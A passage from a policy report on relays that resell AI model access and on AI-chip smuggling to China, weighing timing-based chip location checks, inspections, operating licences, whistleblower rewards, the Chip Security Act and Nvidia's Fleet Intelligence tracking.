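This is evidence against the theoretical prediction that removing a market's record-keeper harms the market more than removing a seller. A drug dealer who uses the same name and encryption key on several sites can keep part of his reputation when one closes. Relay operators could do much the same, so closing a site that ranks relays might inconvenience their customers for only a few weeks.

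### The same method for relays and chips

The table lists the inputs for both trades. "Measured" means someone has systematically counted suppliers or users, and "inferred" means the judgement comes from individual cases or from how the trade works.

| Input | Relays | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Inferred: many sellers, replacement within hours | Inferred: a new shell company can apply to another supplier |
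| Payment | Inferred: customers mostly use two Chinese services | Unknown: nobody has counted the banks involved |
| Hosting | Measured: hundreds of networks, none dominant | Unknown: how many data centres in China accept smuggled servers |
| Software | Measured: two programs dominate one scan; inferred: alternatives are easy to find | Unknown: how much buyers need Nvidia's updates |
| Servers | Inferred: any cheap rented machine will do | Inferred: few makers, slow and expensive to replace |
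| Freight | Not needed | Inferred: many firms and several routes |

Only two of the eleven relevant cells include a measurement, and neither of the inputs measured looks hard to replace. For chips, the most obvious bottleneck is the servers, which favours controls on server makers and their distributors. For relays, accounts may be scarce if a few recruiters supply most of them.

A model provider could investigate this with its own test purchases. It could buy credit from a relay, send a request containing a unique phrase, and search its records for that phrase. A match would identify the account the relay used, and repeated requests would reveal more of the relay's accounts. If there was no match, the relay might have substituted another model or reached the real one through a cloud platform. The provider could test 100 relays to learn whether accounts with the same registration patterns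 kept appearing. Relay operators might respond by screening new customers, but the medicine sellers' experience suggests that this would lose them sales.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Spammers relied on a small number of banks to process payments, and relay payments look even more concentrated, since most customers use WeChat or Alipay. But brand owners could put pressure on the spammers' banks through Visa, which could fine a bank in Azerbaijan because the bank needed its network. Neither Visa nor Anthropic has similar leverage over a yuan payment between two people in China.

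Levchenko and colleagues noted that selling the advertised goods might be legal in the countries where the sellers' banks were located, and suggested that American banks could refuse to send American customers' payments to those banks. This would have worked without help from Azerbaijan, because the payments started in the West. Relay customers and their payment services are in China, and the operators often are too, so only the Chinese authorities could use the same approach. They have acted against relays, but for reasons other than enforcing Anthropic's terms.

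Cards matter more when relay suppliers pay for subscriptions, because Anthropic is then the merchant. It can identify the bank that issued a card from the first digits of the card number, and it could refuse cards from issuers that relay suppliers often use. Some medicine sellers blocked investigators' cards this way, and McCoy and colleagues had to work with several issuers to keep buying. Relay suppliers could probably switch issuers too, while lawful customers with a blocked card would have to pay another way.

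Sellers can also use cryptocurrency to get around the card networks. McCoy and colleagues reported in 2012 that software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin had little success. But the drug marketplaces ran on Bitcoin and survived repeated closures, so the software sellers probably struggled with Bitcoin mainly because their customers weren't used to it. Programmers who already know how to get around a regional block would find it easier to use.

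Chip smugglers may be more exposed to financial pressure than relays, because someone has to pay a server supplier outside China, often tens of millions of dollars at a time. A bank could have questioned the wire transfers from China to Hsu's dormant company before any servers shipped. A study like *Click Trajectories* would trace the payments in several smuggling cases to see whether the same few banks kept appearing.

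## Tests of chip location checks and other hardware controls

A bank may stop an order for servers by questioning a suspicious payment, but somebody still has to check that delivered servers stay with the buyer. Inspectors tried to check in the Supermicro case, but prosecutors say the defendants showed them replicas. Some researchers and members of Congress therefore want to check a chip's location electronically.

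### How a chip can show where it is

Satellite navigation is not much use for this. GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed timing how quickly a chip answers a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* accepts that this is much less precise than GPS but argues that it is harder to fake. The check has four steps:

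1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and measures how long the round trip took.
4. The server converts that time into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds must be within 800 km of it, an area that includes all of peninsular Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer over fibre, and more than 17 even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light.

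A relay in Singapore wouldn't help a smuggler, because the random number would still have to travel to the chip in Shenzhen and back. The relay could answer in time only if it had a copy of the chip's key. The method therefore depends on keeping that key secret.

A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one, of 30 milliseconds for example, could come from Shenzhen or from a Malaysian data centre with a poor connection. The verifier therefore needs landmark servers close to the chips, preferably several, so that the circles of possible locations overlap in a small area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that accuracy matters most near a border with a restricted country. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a server there would not prove that the chip was in Vietnam.

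### Tests on real chips

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested how accurately timing can locate rented machines. Two of the three tests used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices.

| Machine tested | Usable measuring points | Radius of the smallest circle | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 10 |
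| Server with a V100, an older Nvidia chip | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| Server with a B200 | 168 | 79 km | 11 of 11 |

The fastest reply in the B200 test took 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79 km circle. Combining all the measurements put the server within 44 km of its stated location, compared with 270 km for the V100. The Sofia test could not rule out Reykjavik. (The paper counts 11 false locations in that test, but its list includes the true one.)

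These results suggest that timing can easily distinguish Malaysia from China if there are landmark servers within a few hundred kilometres. One of the 169 devices that responded in the B200 test recorded an impossibly fast reply, probably because somebody had registered it in the wrong place. The researchers could discard that result because the other 168 results were consistent. A scheme with only three or four landmarks per country would be much more vulnerable to an error or to somebody taking control of a server.

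Alpay and Alpay timed the server's network connection, not a signed reply from the chip, so the timing alone doesn't show that the chip was in the same place as the server. They tried to identify the chip by its "fingerprint", the tiny differences in how long its parts take to reach its memory. The fingerprint distinguished two chips with 100 percent accuracy, but these were different models, which makes the task easier. They also say that their method is not tamper-proof and works for cooperative owners.

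Fingerprints might still help if keys turn out to be insecure. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. In small tests, their fingerprinting method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. A registry would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them the same model, and the tests were too small to establish whether the method could do that.

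Developers have also demonstrated the version with a signed reply on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) call this prototype rudimentary in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Nvidia has since built software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that the software can indicate which country a chip is in and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services.

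### What a location check would miss

A chip can't respond to a location check until somebody installs it and connects it to a network, so it can disappear on the way to the data centre without failing a check. In the Malaysian case involving 2,400 chips, the machines reached a data centre and stayed there for some weeks. They would have passed every check until the smugglers unplugged them, and then they would have stopped responding.

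A location check can therefore expose smuggling only if somebody investigates when chips stop responding. Some chips stop responding for legitimate reasons, such as being replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, owners of 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, or about nine a week. Investigators would easily notice if 2,400 chips at one site stopped responding on the same day, but they might never notice a dealer who took five a month from different sites.

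The investigator also needs to know which chips should respond to a location check. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry in which BIS would record each controlled chip's serial number and owner. Ideally, the registry would include resales between foreign companies, but they acknowledge that some resellers and governments may not cooperate.

Chips already sold would need a software update before their location could be checked, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. The check therefore can't locate smuggled chips already in China. But if most lawful owners took part in the checks, investigators could concentrate on the chips that nobody had accounted for.

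Nor can a location check reveal who is using a chip, so INF Tech's rented servers in Indonesia would have passed.

The location check doesn't disable chips, so a server that has reached Shenzhen would keep working. But it might alert BIS the day a shipment goes missing, when agents could still stop the shipment at a port or block the buyer's next order.

### Inspections and requests to return chips

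In September 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the costs and benefits of location checks. They concluded that timing checks and physical inspections were the two best methods, and that timing checks were more cost-effective. They thought the most effective system would probably use timing checks plus a small number of inspections.

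Timing checks are attractive because they could check chips more often than inspectors could for a similar amount of money. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year (100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the average pay of the BIS staff needed for such work at $240,000 a year, so the annual server budget would employ 10 to 52 people. Ignoring travel costs, if each of them inspected 20 data centres a year (an invented figure), they would make 200 to 1,040 visits in total. Each visit would show where the chips were on one day, while landmark servers could check every connected chip daily. Chip makers would probably pay for the servers, but the government would have to pay its own inspectors.

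Avellar and Grunewald also rate several methods that BIS or independent auditors could introduce within about a year:

| Method | Effectiveness, in their view | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timing checks | High | Cover only chips that are connected |
| On-site inspections | High | Expensive, and owners can stage them |
| Random requests to return chips | High | Need a registry and trained staff abroad |
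| Live video inspections | Medium | Owners can fake the pictures |
| Checks of export documents | Low | Owners can forge papers or hide behind other companies |

Nobody has yet used timing checks or return requests to enforce export controls, so those two ratings are predictions.

Inspectors can learn from the Supermicro case. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that they test whether the equipment works and look for signs that someone has tampered with the labels. They should also verify who is showing them around, because, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. During a video inspection, an auditor can ask staff to do unpredictable things, such as hold up a code or open a particular server, which makes it harder to use a prepared or computer-generated video.

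Even careful inspectors can visit only the places they know about. In Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated its early inspections on individual facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. BIS would have a similar problem with a Chinese data centre full of smuggled chips, since nobody would declare it.

Under a return request, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate. These requests are much more likely to expose a large diversion than a small one. If a company claims to have 2,400 chips but has smuggled 600 of them to China, a request for ten has a 94 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 24 are gone, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

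A courier could fly a single chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur within two days. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring the owner to use an established shipping company, which would make it harder to hide where the package came from. They don't expect requests to send in chips to disrupt lawful owners much, because data centres already replace faulty chips and BIS could lend them substitutes.

### Reports from sellers, owners and insiders

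A sworn declaration is the cheapest check and probably the weakest, as Hsu's signed acknowledgement of the licence rules showed. It can still help prosecutors, because proving that somebody lied to the government may be easier than proving where the chips went.

Resale reports would be more useful to BIS if both the buyer and the seller had to file them, because investigators could look for reports that didn't match. The Chip Security Act would create a duty to report diversion, which distributors do not have now. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the original bill would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

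The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected if their original information leads to a successful case, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to set up a secure reporting site within 120 days and open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. The bill would forbid employers from punishing staff who lawfully report violations. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Congressional leaders did not include it among the three chip bills they cleared for the annual defence bill in December.

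The reward could be very attractive to an employee of a large company. On a fine like the $252 million that Applied Materials and its affiliate agreed to pay, a whistleblower would get between $25 million and $76 million. But the reward is paid from fines the government has collected, so an employee who reports a shell company with no assets may get nothing. That employee may also be in a country where American law can't protect them from retaliation. The bill would therefore do most to expose wrongdoing at established firms. That would still be valuable, because the largest alleged scheme needed help from inside Supermicro.

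### Chips that need permission to run

An operating licence would address two weaknesses of location checks: it could stop a chip from working, and it could do so even if the owner kept the chip offline. The government, or a company acting for it, would issue each chip a digital licence with an expiry date. The chip would check the licence before running and would need a new one when it expired. The issuer could refuse to renew the licence if the chip was in the wrong place.

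Suppose each licence lasts 90 days. A chip smuggled to China ten days after a renewal would work for another 80 days and then stop. A shorter licence would stop smuggled chips sooner, but it would also give lawful data centres less time to recover if the licensing system broke down. An attacker who took control of that system might be able to shut down thousands of chips at once.

CNAS (2024) proposed introducing such licences in stages. Makers could begin with a software update for exported chips, then build chips that show permanent evidence of tampering, and eventually build tamper-proof ones. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed building off-switches into the next generation of chips with standard circuit components, so that factories would not need new manufacturing methods. Such a design can't be added to chips already in use.

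Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, has supported this idea since at least 2025. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that his original plan would have tracked chips and stopped unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, does not include the startup block. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, which summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that requires advanced chips to verify an operating licence before they connect.

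### What the Chip Security Act would require

Accounts differ on whether the Chip Security Act requires location technology. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported in March that the version approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee does not require location tracking or remote shutdown. But the House Select Committee on China said in a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable that the bill requires the Commerce Department to introduce location verification.

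Both descriptions can be correct, because a company can verify a chip's location without putting a tracker in it. As introduced in May 2025, the bill defined a "chip security mechanism" as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", according to Rep. Huizenga's office's *Chip Security Act* (2025). A later draft published by the House Rules Committee gives periodic on-site audits as an example. Under the version that the committee approved on March 26, 2026, exporters might use on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Infobae lists the same three options.

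The bill became easier to comply with in other ways. Its original version gave the industry 180 days after enactment to introduce the mechanisms. According to ZDNet Korea, the committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to write rules for reporting unauthorised chip movements and changes of end user. Companies' existing security practices count as mechanisms, and the department may waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness. The committee approved this version by 42 votes to 0.

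The Chip Security Act had not become law by December 4, 2026. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that day that the last congressional leader whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill. Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed little. She wrote that the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which again allows a choice between the two.

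If the act passes, its effect will depend heavily on which mechanisms the Commerce Department accepts. A rule that required timing checks, a registry and an investigation whenever chips stopped responding would be much harder to evade than one that accepted sworn declarations, which would add little to the paperwork that Hsu was willing to sign. The Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to need only ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, and very few additional people to face penalties.

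The AI Overwatch Act mainly restricts which chips companies may sell. According to Eastland, it would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, such as the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes that it will refuse licences to export such chips to China, so the act would mainly prevent the administration from changing that policy. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House added a provision aimed at stopping Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres.

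An earlier House version would also have required the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain export licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress could then have blocked a licence by passing a joint resolution.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that the Chip Security Act's requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. In July 2025, it and other trade groups had asked for a full technical review before any legislation. The groups also wanted developers to show that the technology worked "at a global deployment scale". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it.

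The trade groups are right that the published tests are small, but that is a better reason to introduce the checks gradually than to delay them. The Commerce Department could begin with chips bound for the countries in its November licensing rule, publish how often lawful chips failed the check, and extend the checks if the results were good.

Nvidia's private view may be more favourable than its trade association's. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that company representatives had said that of course they could meet the bill's requirements, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", which gives the account some public support.

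How long location checks would take to introduce is less clear. Major changes to a chip's design typically take two or three years, so some critics considered the original 180-day deadline unrealistic. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replied that Nvidia's chips already contain the key that location checks need, Transformer reports. IAPS estimated that a software-based system could be ready in as little as six months.

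Nvidia has also argued that kill switches and hidden access would make its chips less secure. A timing check requires neither, and it doesn't expose the data that a chip is processing. The argument applies more strongly to operating licences, because they are designed to let someone outside the data centre disable a chip.

The company also worries that foreign customers won't trust chips that an American authority can track. Chinese officials questioned the security of Nvidia's products after the bill appeared, and some buyers might turn to Huawei, although its chips are still well behind. The bill's sponsors expect the opposite effect, writing in the bill that better detection of smuggling could allow more countries to receive larger shipments with fewer formalities. Some customers may accept a location check in return for faster delivery, but knowing that the check is only accurate to within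 100 km probably won't reassure a government that fears American surveillance.

Nvidia's remaining objection is that location checks are not foolproof. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* agrees that software is easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that software checks would still deter large projects, because smugglers would have to falsify the locations of many thousands of chips. Software checks would do less to keep a few dozen chips away from a military research institute.

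### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia introduced a monitoring system called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. The data-centre owner installs a small open-source program on each server. That program sends information about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service, but it can only read data and can't disable a chip. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence works with three generations of chips but can cryptographically confirm the identity of only the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not of the older H100 and H200.

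The program was voluntary at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia began requiring the program for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners.

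On November 30 the company extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will use the program to verify chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections. The company also plans physical checks after delivery.

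Nvidia now demands tracking from its own customers, which weakens the claim that tracking is unworkable but doesn't yet show that the program catches smugglers. Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect, exactly how it will verify locations during an audit, or what happens to a customer who refuses. The program covered more than 100,000 chips at the end of November, while Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000. A shell company that claims to be buying servers for its own use, as Company-1 allegedly did, might not count as a neocloud.
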